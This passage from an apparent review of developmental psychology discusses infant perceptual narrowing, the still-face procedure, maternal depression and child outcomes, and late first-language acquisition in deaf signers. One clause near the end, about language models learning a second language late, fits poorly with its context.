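Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested infants from English-speaking homes on two pairs of consonants that English doesn't distinguish. Hindi has one *t* made with the tongue at the teeth and another with the tongue curled back. Nthlakampx, a Salish language of British Columbia that the paper calls Thompson, has two *k*-like sounds made at different points at the back of the mouth. All five Nthlakampx-speaking adults could tell the second pair apart, but only three of ten English-speaking adults could. The infants started out much closer to the native speakers:

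| Age | Passed on Hindi pair | Passed on Nthlakampx pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An infant counted as failing on a foreign pair only if it could distinguish English *ba* from *da* both before and after that test, so boredom is unlikely to explain the failures. This rule made the procedure harder to complete for older infants, who often wanted to go to the toy instead of looking at it. Only 60 per cent of the oldest group finished, against 85 per cent of the younger ones. Werker and Tees therefore followed six cooperative infants over time. All six could distinguish both foreign pairs at 6 to 8 months, and none could distinguish either at 10 to 12 months, though they could still distinguish the English pair.

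They also tested three infants aged 11 to 12 months from homes where people mainly spoke Hindi or Nthlakampx. All three could tell apart the two consonants from their home language. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that the decline depends on what an infant hears, not on a general difficulty with hard sounds at that age. Later studies using other methods, including recordings of brain activity, have found the same decline for most foreign consonants.

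### Monkey faces and unfamiliar human faces

In 2002 Olivier Pascalis, Michelle de Haan and Charles Nelson looked for a similar change in the perception of faces. Scientific American reported that adults and nine-month-olds looked longer at a new human face than at one they had just seen, but looked about equally long at new and familiar monkey faces. Six-month-olds could tell both human and monkey faces apart.

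The same seems to happen with human faces from groups an infant rarely sees. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2007), in *The Other-Race Effect Develops During Infancy*, tested Caucasian infants on African, Middle Eastern, Chinese and Caucasian faces. According to *Perceptual Narrowing in Speech and Face Recognition*, three-month-olds could tell individuals apart in all four groups, six-month-olds in two, and nine-month-olds only in their own. Kelly, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Development of the other-race effect during infancy*, found that Chinese nine-month-olds could distinguish Chinese faces but not African or Caucasian ones, so the first result did not depend on Caucasian faces being easier to tell apart.

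The age at which this begins is less certain. Studies that crop the hair and outline from the photographs tend to find an advantage for familiar groups at three or four months, while studies with whole faces find it later. Maurer and Werker suggest that three-month-olds can recognize almost any face by its hair and outline, and are only starting to use the features inside it, beginning with the kinds of face they see most. Chien, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Developing the Own-Race Advantage in 4-, 6-, and 9-Month-Old Taiwanese Infants*, also favour an explanation based on learning. Their four-month-olds saw cropped Taiwanese, Caucasian and Filipino faces, and could tell only the Taiwanese ones apart, in the easiest of three tests. If that explanation is right, the apparent loss of skill with unfamiliar faces is partly a gain in skill with familiar ones.

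### Gains as well as losses

Experience may do more than preserve the distinctions infants use, although the term "narrowing" suggests that they start with every distinction and lose the ones they don't use. Gilbert Gottlieb, who muted ducklings and found that they needed to hear their own calls, had already proposed that experience can maintain an existing ability, speed up its development, raise its final level, or bring it into existence.

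The ability to distinguish speech sounds develops in several ways. Most infants can tell *n* from *ng* at the end of a syllable, as in "pan" and "pang". The two sound much more alike at the start of a syllable, where few languages contrast them. Infants whose language contrasts them there begin to hear the difference at about ten months, and other infants show no sign of hearing it at any age tested. English-learning children can't tell *d* from *th* at the start of a syllable until early childhood, although they hear both all the time.

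The ability to distinguish other foreign sounds doesn't fade. English-speaking adults can still distinguish some Zulu clicks, perhaps because they don't hear them as speech. In *Perceptual Improvement of Lexical Tones in Infants*, English-learning infants got better at telling two Mandarin tones apart between 6–8 and 10–12 months, though English doesn't use tone to distinguish words and studies of other tones have found a decline. Maurer and Werker prefer to call the whole pattern "attunement", and I think they are right. Werker also uses the term in *Phonetic perceptual reorganization across the first year of life* (2024), a retrospective on the original study.

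Leher Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that studies of narrowing have tested too limited a range of infants. Much of the best-known work tested children from homes with only one language. Bilingual infants keep the distinctions of both their languages, and some studies find that they also keep distinctions found in neither. For example, eight-month-olds growing up with Spanish and Catalan could tell French from English by watching silent films of people talking, while infants hearing only Spanish or only Catalan could not. Researchers disagree about whether this is an advantage or a delay. Either way, the end of the first year may be the usual age of decline only for monolingual infants.

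### Picture books of monkeys

If infants stop telling monkeys apart because they never see any, showing them monkeys should help. In *Plasticity of Face Processing in Infancy*, Pascalis, Scott and colleagues (2005) gave the parents of 18 six-month-olds pictures of six Barbary macaques, each with its own name. The parents showed the pictures for a minute or two a day for two weeks, then less often until the infants were nine months old. In a test with monkeys they had never seen, these infants spent 55.8 per cent of their looking time on the new face, compared with 49.8 per cent for 13 nine-month-olds who had not been given the pictures.

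The effect is small. An infant who looked at the screen for all ten seconds of the test would have spent about 5.6 seconds on the new monkey and 4.4 on the old one. Each infant had only one trial, and the researchers compared each group with chance, not directly with each other. But the trained infants had scored almost the same at six months (56.2 per cent), as would be expected if they had kept the ability.

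The names seem to matter, because in a later study by Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson, infants who saw the pictures without names, or heard every animal called "monkey", did not keep the ability to tell monkey faces apart. Maurer and Werker think that individual names draw attention to the differences between faces, while a shared label draws attention to what they have in common. *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy* (Heron-Delaney and colleagues, 2011) used the same method with Chinese faces. Caucasian infants who had a picture book of six individually named Chinese faces could still distinguish new Chinese faces at nine months, unlike a control group that had seen Caucasian faces.

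### Mandarin in person and on a screen

Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, ran a similar study with speech. Nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes in the United States attended twelve 25-minute laboratory sessions over four weeks. Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys, often making eye contact and using their names. A control group had similar sessions in English. In a second experiment, other infants watched high-quality video of the same Mandarin speakers and materials, or heard only the sound. Afterwards, the researchers used head turns to test whether all the infants could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English lacks.

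| Sessions | Infants who finished | Average attention (1 to 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 of 16 | 3.5 | 65.7% correct |
| Live English | 11 of 16 | 3.6 | 56.7% correct |
| Mandarin on video | 15 of 16 | 2.8 | No better than live English |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 of 16 | 1.5 | No better than live English |

About five hours of live Mandarin brought the infants to roughly the level of infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives. Infants who were given recordings instead showed no measurable learning, although they heard about 50 per cent more syllables. Nobody tested the infants before the sessions, so it is unclear whether the live sessions preserved an ability or restored one they had lost.

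The groups were small, and the researchers randomly assigned infants to groups within each experiment, but not to live or recorded sessions. More infants dropped out of the live groups than the recorded ones. If the weaker learners were the ones who left, the live Mandarin group's score is too high, though the live English group lost almost as many infants and still scored lower.

It is also unclear which feature of the live sessions helped infants learn. The speakers were physically present and could respond to the infants, and the infants paid more attention to them than to recordings. Kuhl and colleagues point out that infants paid more attention to the video than to the sound alone but did not learn more from it, though attention may help only above a certain level. Maurer and Werker report that follow-up studies suggest attention explains why live sessions succeed.

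Infants can learn some things from recordings. Infants of 8 to 10 months regained the ability to distinguish Asian faces after three weeks of watching videos of Asian women talking and singing. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* also cites 12-month-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. Infants can even learn speech sounds from a loudspeaker if the lesson is simple enough. In one method, they hear syllables from an eight-step series running from one consonant to another. If most of the syllables come from near the two ends, infants become better at telling the ends apart, and if most come from the middle, they become worse. Two to four minutes of listening is enough at 6 to 8 months, and about twice as long works at 10 months.

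Kuhl's recordings were much harder to learn from because the two test syllables made up only 7 per cent of a stream of natural speech. A live speaker who looks at a toy while naming it may help an infant find the words in that stream, and therefore their sounds. This would explain why two minutes of recorded syllables, each consistently paired with its own object, also helped nine-month-olds tell two Hindi sounds apart.

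Video calls let researchers study a speaker's responsiveness separately from physical presence. *Let's Chat* describes an experiment in which toddlers met a speaker who was either in the room or on a screen, and either responsive or unresponsive. A responsive speaker on a screen was not enough for them to learn a new word. Although toddlers learning words differ from nine-month-olds learning consonants, the result is evidence against the idea that recordings lack only well-timed replies.

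### Age, exposure and maternal depression

Premature birth helps separate the effects of age and experience, because a baby born three months early has heard speech through the air for three months longer than a full-term baby of the same age since conception. Marcela Peña and colleagues tested whether French infants born up to three months early could tell the Hindi consonants apart. The premature infants still could ten months after birth, when full-term infants no longer show the ability. Their ability declined about 12 weeks later, at the usual age counted from conception. The extra months of listening evidently didn't bring the decline forward, so the maturity of the brain seems to limit when hearing speech can cause it.

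The timing of this narrowing can still shift. Maurer and Werker describe a 2012 study by Whitney Weikum and colleagues of infants whose mothers had been depressed during pregnancy. Infants exposed before birth to antidepressants that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped distinguishing the Hindi consonants earlier than usual. Infants whose mothers were depressed but did not take these drugs could still distinguish them past the usual age.

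Maurer and Werker presume that depression alters the infant's hormones or brain chemistry. But mothers were not randomly assigned to depression or treatment, and depression can also change what an infant hears. Lam-Cassettari and Kohlhoff (2020), in *Effect of maternal depression on infant-directed speech to prelinguistic infants*, recorded 13 mothers with symptoms of depression and 13 without as they played with their six-month-olds. Those with symptoms spoke less, at a lower average pitch, and took longer to reply. Schaadt, Zsido and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Postpartum Maternal Mood With Infant Speech Perception*, found that lower maternal mood two months after birth was associated with a smaller change in infants' brain responses to syllable pitch by six and a half months. Neither study measured narrowing, but both make it harder to attribute the delay to prenatal chemistry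 alone.

### Expected speech, individual languages

Narrowing combines the experience-expectant and experience-dependent development that Greenough and his colleagues distinguished. Nearly every infant meets faces and speech, but the particular faces and language differ between infants. Newborns' broad preferences direct them towards both faces and speech. They like top-heavy patterns, which include faces, and they prefer speech to artificial sounds. They like rhesus monkey calls as much as speech, but by three months they prefer human speech. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that language learning is experience-expectant, because speech reliably reaches infants in a social setting. That doesn't mean every infant needs storybooks and direct address. Tseltal babies learn words although they hear little speech directed at them, and Kuhl's experiment had no group that only overheard live conversation.

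An English-learning infant who can no longer hear the Hindi distinction has therefore still received the expected input, speech, and its perception has adjusted to the language it heard. Sugita's monkeys, by contrast, missed a whole category of expected input because they were reared without seeing faces, and their perception of faces adjusted only after they saw some.

Later experience can still change speech perception, though usually with more effort. Adults can get better at distinguishing foreign consonants with training, but they seldom reach the level of native speakers. Adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families as children, and no longer heard Korean, were no better at distinguishing its consonants than other French adults. Another study followed 12 adults who had heard Korean early in life, 11 of them adopted into American homes before their first birthday. After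 two weeks of university Korean, they distinguished Korean consonants better than classmates who had grown up with only English. The adoptees may have been more motivated, but their advantage suggests that a language heard in the first year can have a lasting effect that ordinary tests miss.

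## Infants' responses when a parent stops responding

The American infants who learned nothing from recordings of Mandarin had no speaker who could respond to them, but the recordings also differed from live sessions in other ways. Psychologists can study responsiveness more directly by asking a parent to stop responding. If infants have come to anticipate a parent's contingent responses, such as smiling back at them, their behaviour should change when the responses stop.

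### The still-face procedure

Tronick and four colleagues introduced the best-known version in 1978, in *The Infant's Response to Entrapment Between Contradictory Messages in Face-to-Face Interaction*. The infant sits in a seat facing a parent, usually the mother, for three phases of a minute or two each:

1. **Play.** The parent plays as usual, but without toys and without picking the infant up.
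2. **Still face.** The parent looks at the infant with a neutral expression and doesn't speak, touch or react.
3. **Reunion.** The parent starts playing again.

According to *Intersubjectivity*, infants typically first try to win the parent back with smiles, gestures and sounds. When this fails, they look away and may turn their heads or arch their backs. When the parent starts responding again, they usually cheer up and re-engage, though often with some hesitation. Tronick and his colleagues thought the parent was sending contradictory messages, inviting play by facing the infant but refusing it by keeping a still face.

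Recordings of infants' voices only partly support the idea that infants are trying to get a reply. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* reports that infants as young as three months vocalized for longer during the still face. But they vocalized as much or more after the mother resumed play, so some of the increase may be agitation.

By 2009 researchers had used the procedure in more than 80 studies, and Judi Mesman and colleagues combined the results in a meta-analysis. According to Li's summary in *The beginning of infant self-regulation* (2021), infants on average smiled less, looked at the parent less and fussed more during the still face. Smiling and looking increased again at the reunion, but smiling stayed below its original level, and fussing did not decline significantly. Looking returned to its original level in infants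 under four months but not in those aged four or five months.

### Dutch and Chinese infants

Most of these studies tested Western infants with their mothers. Li and colleagues tested 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese four-month-olds at home, with the mother on one visit and the father on another. Coders scored smiling, looking and fussing from 0 to 3 in each phase. Once stable differences between infants were set aside, the phase of the session accounted for about 51 per cent of the remaining variation in smiling, 20 per cent in looking and 7 per cent in fussing. The averages conceal large differences between infants:

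| Infants who | Dutch, with mother | Dutch, with father | Chinese, with mother | Chinese, with father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiled less when the parent went still | 72% | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| Looked at the parent less | 51% | 47% | 45% | 44% |
| Fussed more | 22% | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| Smiled more again at the reunion | 43% | 28% | 37% | 28% |
| Did not fuss in any phase | 65% | 63% | 69% | 70% |

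About two-thirds of the infants never fussed, so the average rise in distress here came from a minority. Scientific American's *Ed Tronick and the "Still Face Experiment"*, however, describes the still face as more disturbing to infants than other breaks in normal social interaction. A four-point scale misses small changes, and other samples have reacted more strongly. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry, and maternal anxiety* describes a version adapted for smartphones, in which 53 per cent of infants showed the effect for negative emotion and 68 per cent for positive emotion. A fall in smiling is the more dependable sign that an infant has noticed the change.

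Changes in smiling and looking did not differ between Dutch and Chinese infants. Dutch infants fussed more when their parents went still, while Chinese infants' fussing hardly changed. The difference in fussing may reflect how parents in each country treat displays of emotion, but it was small, and the Dutch infants' seats were on a table while the Chinese infants' seats were on the ground.

Li counted only four earlier studies outside the West. Infants in mainland China, Taiwan and Ecuador smiled and looked less during the still face, as expected, although smiling did not recover in Taiwan. Japanese infants did not show the usual change in looking. Results for distress were inconsistent even within East Asia. Kisilevsky and colleagues saw very little grimacing in mainland China in 1998, while infants in Taiwan grew steadily more upset through all three phases.

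Most of the Chinese parents in Li's study had degrees, and 40 of the 63 families came through one hospital in Shenzhen. They can't represent communities where babies spend much of the day on someone's back and seldom play face to face. Those babies might find the seat stranger than a parent's still face. A fair test for them might have the person carrying the baby stop adjusting to its movements.

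### Lost replies or a blank face

A parent who holds a still face stops replying to the infant, but also stops moving, speaking and touching, and looks blank. Any of these changes might upset the infant. The blank expression is probably not the main cause. In a 1997 study by Barbara D'Entremont and Darwin Muir, five-month-olds looked and smiled less when adults held a still expression, whether it was happy, neutral or sad.

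Newborns also react when an adult stops responding. In *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017) tested 84 babies in their first four days of life and again about a day later. Both times, the babies looked away and cried more while the adult's face was still. They can't have learned much about face-to-face play by then, so the reaction may begin as a built-in response to an unresponsive face. But they stayed distressed after the adult began responding again, which makes it harder to rule out tiredness.

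In a 1985 experiment, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen removed mothers' responses to their infants while keeping almost everything else the same. Each mother and infant first saw and heard each other live over closed-circuit television. The researchers then replaced the mother's image with a recording of her from earlier in the same session. She still smiled, talked and moved, but her behaviour no longer depended on what the infant was doing. Only four infants took part, all about two months old. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* reports that the infants looked at their mothers significantly less during the replay.

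The replay came after the live session, so the infants could have been getting bored or tired. In 1998, Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian tried to repeat the finding in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?* and found no reliable difference in how infants responded to live and replayed mothers. In *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds*, Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999) switched from live to replay and back without a break. The infants looked and smiled less during the replay and engaged again when the mother's live image returned, a recovery that boredom alone can't easily explain.

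An infant's mood may explain some of the disagreement. In *Expression of negative affect during face-to-face interaction*, Braarud and Stormark (2006) observed infants aged two to four months in three live sequences with their mothers and two that were out of step. In one out-of-step sequence, the infant watched a replay of the mother. In the other, the mother watched a replay of the infant, so the infant saw her in real time but responding to something it had done earlier. Calmer infants looked at their mothers more than elsewhere only during the live sequences. More distressed infants showed no such difference. The researchers grouped the infants by their behaviour during the experiment itself, so the evidence is weaker than if they had grouped them beforehand.

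A replayed mother can also seem to respond by chance. If she smiles every few seconds, many of her recorded smiles will happen to follow a sound from the infant, and a 30-second clip leaves little time for the infant to notice that she isn't responding. Failure to react is therefore weak evidence that an infant cannot detect contingency. Two-month-olds probably can detect its loss if they are calm and the switch to the replay is smooth. Their reaction to a replay is much less reliable than their reaction to a still face, which suggests that the missing movement, voice and touch account for a good part of the still-face effect.

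### Perfect and imperfect contingency

The psychologist John Watson proposed measuring contingency in both directions. Suppose an infant makes ten sounds and its mother smiles just after six of them. The chance that a sound brings a smile is 6/10, or 0.6. If she smiles twelve times in total, the chance that a smile followed a sound is 6/12, or 0.5. When the infant kicks and watches its own leg, both values are close to 1, because the leg it sees moves whenever it kicks and at no other time. Parents also respond to what the infant does, but less consistently.

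György Gergely and Watson (1999) built on this difference in *Early social-emotional development*, proposing that infants have an innate mechanism for detecting contingency. For roughly the first three months it favours perfect contingency, which helps infants learn what belongs to their own bodies. It then favours high but imperfect contingency, which draws them towards other people. They use the term social biofeedback for a parent's exaggerated imitation of an infant's expressions, which gives the infant a visible sign of its own emotional state.

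The main experimental support came from Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*. Infants watched live video of their own moving legs beside video that did not match their movements. Five-month-olds preferred the mismatched legs, while three-month-olds had no consistent preference as a group. This is consistent with infants losing interest in perfect contingency, but the mismatched video had no contingency at all, so the experiment doesn't show that they come to prefer imperfect contingency. Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues (2007), in *Facing the perfect contingency*, found something similar when 14 infants saw themselves on screen, live or replayed. The responses that changed with age lasted longer at nine weeks than at thirteen, although only ten infants came back for the later test.

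Other work makes a clean switch less likely. In *Self or (M)other*, infants felt touches while watching someone else receive touches either in or out of time with theirs. They preferred matching touches when watching their mother, but not when watching a stranger. The researchers thought small errors in timing the touches by hand would not matter, because even nine-year-olds can perceive events 1.2 seconds apart as simultaneous. But if infants also perceive events that far apart as simultaneous, they may be unable to use timing alone to tell a quick reply from a perfect one, and would have to rely on how often replies come.

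Infants seem sensitive to how often people respond to them. In *Infants' Sensitivity to Familiar Imperfect Contingencies in Social Interaction* (1998), Ann Bigelow reported that four- and five-month-olds responded most to strangers who were about as responsive as their own mothers. Infants may therefore be ready early on for people to respond to them, and learn from their own families how much response to expect. In Greenough's terms, the readiness would be experience-expectant and the learning would be experience-dependent.

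### When a mother is depressed

An infant's reaction to a minute or two without a response can show that the infant anticipates one, but testing whether infants need responses to develop normally requires studies that follow them for years. Depression after childbirth is the most studied case of prolonged low responsiveness, and researchers have used the still-face procedure as a brief model of it.

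The model exaggerates the difference between depressed mothers and other mothers. *Maternal Depression and Parenting Behavior* (Lovejoy, Graczyk and colleagues, 2000) combined 46 studies that observed mothers with their children. Depressed mothers were more negative by 0.40 standard deviations and more disengaged by 0.29. The average depressed mother was therefore more disengaged than about 61 per cent of other mothers, so many depressed mothers are evidently as responsive as anyone else.

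Infants of depressed mothers may still come to expect different responses from a parent than other infants do. Canet, Gerardin and colleagues (2005) showed two-month-olds 30 seconds of their mother live on video, 30 seconds of replay and another 30 seconds live. Infants of non-depressed mothers smiled less during the replay and recovered afterwards. Infants of depressed mothers made fewer unhappy faces during the replay, but smiled less and less throughout. The researchers interpreted this as a milder, delayed and longer-lasting reaction. These infants could also have tired sooner, and a comparison with 90 seconds of uninterrupted live video would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

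Mesman's meta-analysis found no clear link between maternal depression and infants' behaviour during the still face. Graham and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* that infants of depressed mothers may use positive expressions to calm themselves, so even a smile is hard to interpret.

The long-term associations are mostly modest. Across 193 studies, Goodman, Rouse and colleagues (2011), in *Maternal Depression and Child Psychopathology*, found that a mother's depression had a correlation of 0.23 with anxious or depressed behaviour in her child and 0.21 with aggressive and disruptive behaviour. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between children. Many studies relied on the mother's description of her child, which her own mood may affect.

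Severe depression that persists is more worrying. Netsi, Pearson and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Persistent and Severe Postnatal Depression With Child Outcomes*, analysed data on 9,848 mothers in the west of England. Children whose mothers were severely depressed at both two and eight months after the birth had nearly five times the usual odds of behaviour problems at three and a half, and about seven times the usual odds of depression at 18. But mothers with persistent depression continued to have symptoms up to 11 years after the birth, so the study doesn't show that the children's problems resulted from what happened in infancy.

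### Shared genes and poverty

A depressed mother may pass on a genetic risk as well as provide a different environment. Families who conceived with donated eggs or embryos help separate the two. In *Investigating environmental links between parent depression and child depressive/anxiety symptoms*, Lewis, Rice and colleagues (2011) found that parents' depression was associated with children's symptoms whether or not parent and child were genetically related. Shared genes therefore can't explain the whole association. However, the children were school-aged, and a child's unhappiness can also depress a parent.

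Comparing siblings controls for much of what a family shares, including long-lasting poverty and many of the mother's characteristics. Gjerde, Eilertsen and colleagues (2017) compared over 17,000 Norwegian siblings in *Maternal perinatal and concurrent depressive symptoms and child behavior problems*. Children whose mothers had been more depressed around their birth than around a sibling's did not have reliably more behaviour problems than that sibling. The mother's depression at the time the child was assessed was still associated with behaviour problems. This seriously challenges the idea that low responsiveness in infancy does lasting harm by itself, though sibling comparisons can miss small effects, particularly when mothers' symptoms differ little between births.

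Poverty makes depression more likely and also affects children directly. Goodman and colleagues found stronger associations in low-income families, so having more money may protect children somewhat, perhaps because other people can help look after them. *Chronicity of Maternal Depressive Symptoms, Maternal Sensitivity, and Child Functioning at 36 Months* (NICHD Early Child Care Research Network, 1999), a study of over 1,200 American families, found that mothers with chronic symptoms were the least sensitive during play. Their children did worse on some measures of language and cooperation at age three, and differences in the mothers' sensitivity explained part of this.

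### Treating the mother

Randomized trials avoid most of these problems because they assign mothers to treatment by chance. If a mother's depression harms her child by making her less responsive, successful treatment should make her more responsive and, in time, improve the child's development.

In *Effective Treatment for Postpartum Depression Is Not Sufficient to Improve the Developing Mother–Child Relationship*, Forman, O'Hara and colleagues (2007) assigned 120 depressed mothers to a waiting list or to twelve weeks of interpersonal psychotherapy, which concentrates on relationships and changes of role. They also followed 56 mothers who were not depressed. Therapy relieved the depression and reduced the stress mothers felt as parents, but did not make them more responsive to their infants. Eighteen months later, the treated mothers still described their children as less securely attached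 and more difficult than the non-depressed mothers did. Because the treated mothers' responsiveness did not improve, the trial doesn't show how improving it would have affected the children.

In *Mitigating the Effect of Persistent Postnatal Depression on Child Outcomes*, Stein, Netsi and colleagues (2018) tested a treatment aimed directly at mothers' responsiveness. All 144 mothers received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression that had lasted for months. Half also had video feedback, in which a therapist filmed mother and infant together and reviewed the recording with the mother, pointing out the infant's signals and how she responded. The other half learned muscle relaxation instead. The researchers found no difference between the groups in the children's cognitive development, language, behaviour or attachment at age two.

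Most of the mothers in both groups recovered, and their children scored close to the norms for their age. Treating the depression may have been enough for the children in both groups to develop normally, or children who had only partly lost their mothers' attention may have done well without it. Without an untreated group, which would have been hard to justify ethically, the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

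A trial in rural Pakistan compared depressed mothers who received therapy with others who received only ordinary visits from health workers. Rahman, Malik and colleagues reported in 2008 that 23 per cent of treated mothers were still depressed six months after the birth, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Parents in the treated group also played with their infants more. Maselko, Sikander and colleagues examined the children at about seven and found no difference between the groups in cognitive, emotional or social development (*Effect of an Early Perinatal Depression Intervention on Long-Term Child Development Outcomes*, 2015). The early gain may have faded, or relatives may have supplied responses that the depressed mothers didn't.

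All these children had someone who responded to them at least some of the time. The trials therefore give little support to the claim that a moderate shortage of responses in the first year does lasting damage, and they don't test what happens to a child who gets hardly any. The closest human evidence on such children comes from institutions where staff had too many infants to respond to each one, though those infants also lacked much else.

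## Deaf children without an early first language

Unlike an infant in an understaffed institution, a deaf child of hearing parents may be deprived mainly of language. More than 90 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. A child who also hears too little speech to learn from it can grow up with affection and company but no language they can perceive. Mayberry (2010), in *Early Language Acquisition and Adult Language Ability*, points out that deaf signers are the only group in which researchers find otherwise healthy people who had loving care as children but still acquired little or no language.

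The older evidence on when a first language can be learned came from severely deprived children. The physician Jean Itard spent two years trying to teach French to Victor, the "Wild Boy of Aveyron", who was about 12 when the lessons began, and concluded in 1806 that adolescence was too late to learn language. Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years without human contact, learned some English through intensive teaching but couldn't maintain it as an adult. Both had also suffered many other hardships, including poor nutrition, so their failure to master a language proves little about timing.

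Deaf children first meet sign language at different ages, often for reasons that have little to do with the child. A rural family may live far from a school that uses signs and be unwilling to send the child away. Other parents keep a child in speech-only teaching for years because they think signing means giving up on speech, a belief Mayberry says is mistaken. Deaf children of signing deaf parents, who serve as a comparison group, reach the milestones of sign language at about the ages when hearing children reach those of speech. Sign languages have grammars of their own, and damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere disrupts signing much as it disrupts speaking. Comparing early with late signers therefore means comparing people who are all deaf but differ in their early access to language.

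### Late first and late second languages

Elissa Newport reported in 1990 that the age at which deaf people began learning American Sign Language (ASL) predicted how accurately they understood and produced its complex word forms, even among highly practised signers. In *The long-lasting advantage of learning sign language in childhood*, Mayberry and Eichen (1991) tested 49 signers who had started at ages from birth to 13 and had signed for 42 years on average. The signers watched long, complicated sentences at normal speed or 68 per cent faster, then repeated them from memory. The later they had started, the less grammatical their repetitions were and the less of the original meaning they preserved.

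Early and late learners also made different kinds of mistakes. Early learners tended to substitute signs with related meanings, such as "younger" for "older", while late learners more often substituted signs that only looked similar. In an earlier study, for example, one signer turned "turkey and potato" into "turkey sleep potato", because the ASL signs for "and" and "sleep" differ only in where the hand is. Late learners seem to be so occupied with recognizing the form of a sign that they lose track of the sentence.

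Second languages also get harder to learn with age, so these results could reflect a general decline in language learning. Mayberry (1993), in *First-Language Acquisition After Childhood Differs From Second-Language Acquisition*, separated the two possibilities by testing four groups of nine deaf adults, matched for age as closely as she could manage:

| Group | Age at starting ASL | Language before ASL |
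|---|---|---|
| Native | Birth to 3 | None |
| Childhood | 5 to 8 | Little or no speech |
| Late first language | 9 to 13 | Little speech |
| Late second language | 9 to 15 | Spoken English, until they lost their hearing at 8 to 12 |

All participants had used ASL for at least 20 years, and the average age in each group was about 50. Those who learned ASL late as a second language recalled ASL sentences better than those who learned it equally late as a first language. Among the three groups born deaf, those who started learning ASL later performed worse. Late learners produced the hand movements as well as the other participants, so clumsy signing is unlikely to explain their poorer recall.

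Selection could exaggerate the difference. The late first-language learners had transferred to signing schools because their previous schools judged their speech inadequate, so the group may include children who would have found any language difficult. But seven of the nine late second-language learners had lost their hearing to meningitis, which can injure the brain, and the group still did better than the late first-language learners.

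In *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) asked whether learning a language early helps people learn a later one that uses a different sense. For ASL, they compared deaf adults who had heard speech in early life with deaf adults who had experienced little early language. For English, participants judged whether complex printed sentences were grammatical. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well as hearing adults who had first learned another language, such as Urdu or Spanish. Adults with little early language did poorly in both ASL and English. In a later experiment that used pictures instead of grammar judgements, they still had trouble with passives and relative clauses, although their nonverbal intelligence was normal.

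An early first language, whether spoken or signed, therefore seems to prepare people to learn others. People who learn their first language late have no earlier language to build on, unlike late second-language learners and language models trained on a second language late.

The consequences extend to reading. Charlene Chamberlain and Mayberry found that deaf adults with strong ASL skills read English at a tenth-grade to college level, depending on the test, while those with weak ASL skills read at a third- or fourth-grade level. The two groups' scores did not overlap. They grouped people by ASL skill rather than by the age at which they began learning it, so differences in schooling or general ability may explain part of the gap.

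### Starting at six, thirteen or thirty-one

Some effects appear even when the delay in exposure to language is much shorter. *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language* follows two deaf children, Mei and Cal, who first encountered ASL at six. They made a higher proportion of errors than two native signers, mostly with verbs that change form to agree with their subject or object. They also left out references to people and things where ASL grammar requires them. Both children scored average or above on intelligence tests.

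People who begin learning a first language in adolescence or later make less progress. A deaf boy who received hearing aids in his teens had a limited Spanish vocabulary after four years and had produced just one two-word utterance. A woman whose deafness nobody identified until she was 31 learned about 2,000 English words in ten years, while hearing six-year-olds understand as many as 14,000, and her sentences remained ungrammatical. Two adolescents who began ASL at 13 had replaced most of their gestures with signs within 31 months, but still had severe difficulty understanding ASL after seven years. These cases suggest that late learners acquire vocabulary more easily than sentence structure, though the two people who learned speech relied on hearing aids, which may not have let them hear it clearly.

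### Brain scans of late learners

In *Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity*, Cheng, Roth and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans of three deaf people who had grown up with almost no language to those of 12 deaf native signers and 12 hearing English speakers who had studied ASL. They measured how strongly water in the brain's long fibre tracts diffuses in one direction, a rough indication of how the fibres are organized. The native signers and the hearing speakers did not differ in any of the four tracts examined, so deafness alone apparently leaves these connections intact.

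The clearest difference in the other three was in the left arcuate fasciculus, a tract that links language areas in the temporal and frontal lobes and contributes to understanding complex sentences. The last column gives each person's distance from the average of the 24 controls, in standard deviations:

| Person | Began first language at | Years of signing | Left arcuate fasciculus |
|---|---|---|---|
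| Carlos | 13 | 3 | −1.72 |
| Shawna | 14 | 2 | −0.90 |
| Martin | 21 | 30 | −1.11 |

Only Carlos's value is statistically unusual on this measure. In a normally distributed group, about 18 per cent of people would have a lower value than Shawna. On a second measure, based on the spread of the middle half of the controls, all three fell outside the usual range, but so did three of the controls, apparently because their tract was stronger on the right side. Carlos also differed from the controls more on the right than on the left, which does not fit well with the researchers' view that language deprivation specifically weakens the left side's normal advantage.

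All three also differed in age from the controls, and had missed years of school as well as language. Martin didn't attend school until he was 21. The scans are consistent with early language affecting the brain's wiring, but three people are too few to establish that it does.

Larger studies can separate the effects of learning sign language late from those of lacking a first language. Twomey, Price and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*, scanned 52 proficient users of British Sign Language, deaf and hearing, who had learned it either from birth or after the age of 15. Both deaf and hearing late learners showed more activity in one area towards the back of the brain than those who had signed from birth. The hearing late learners had grown up with speech, so this difference can't come from the absence of a first language.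 Some differences seen in other scans of deaf late learners may also come from learning a sign language late.

### Homesign

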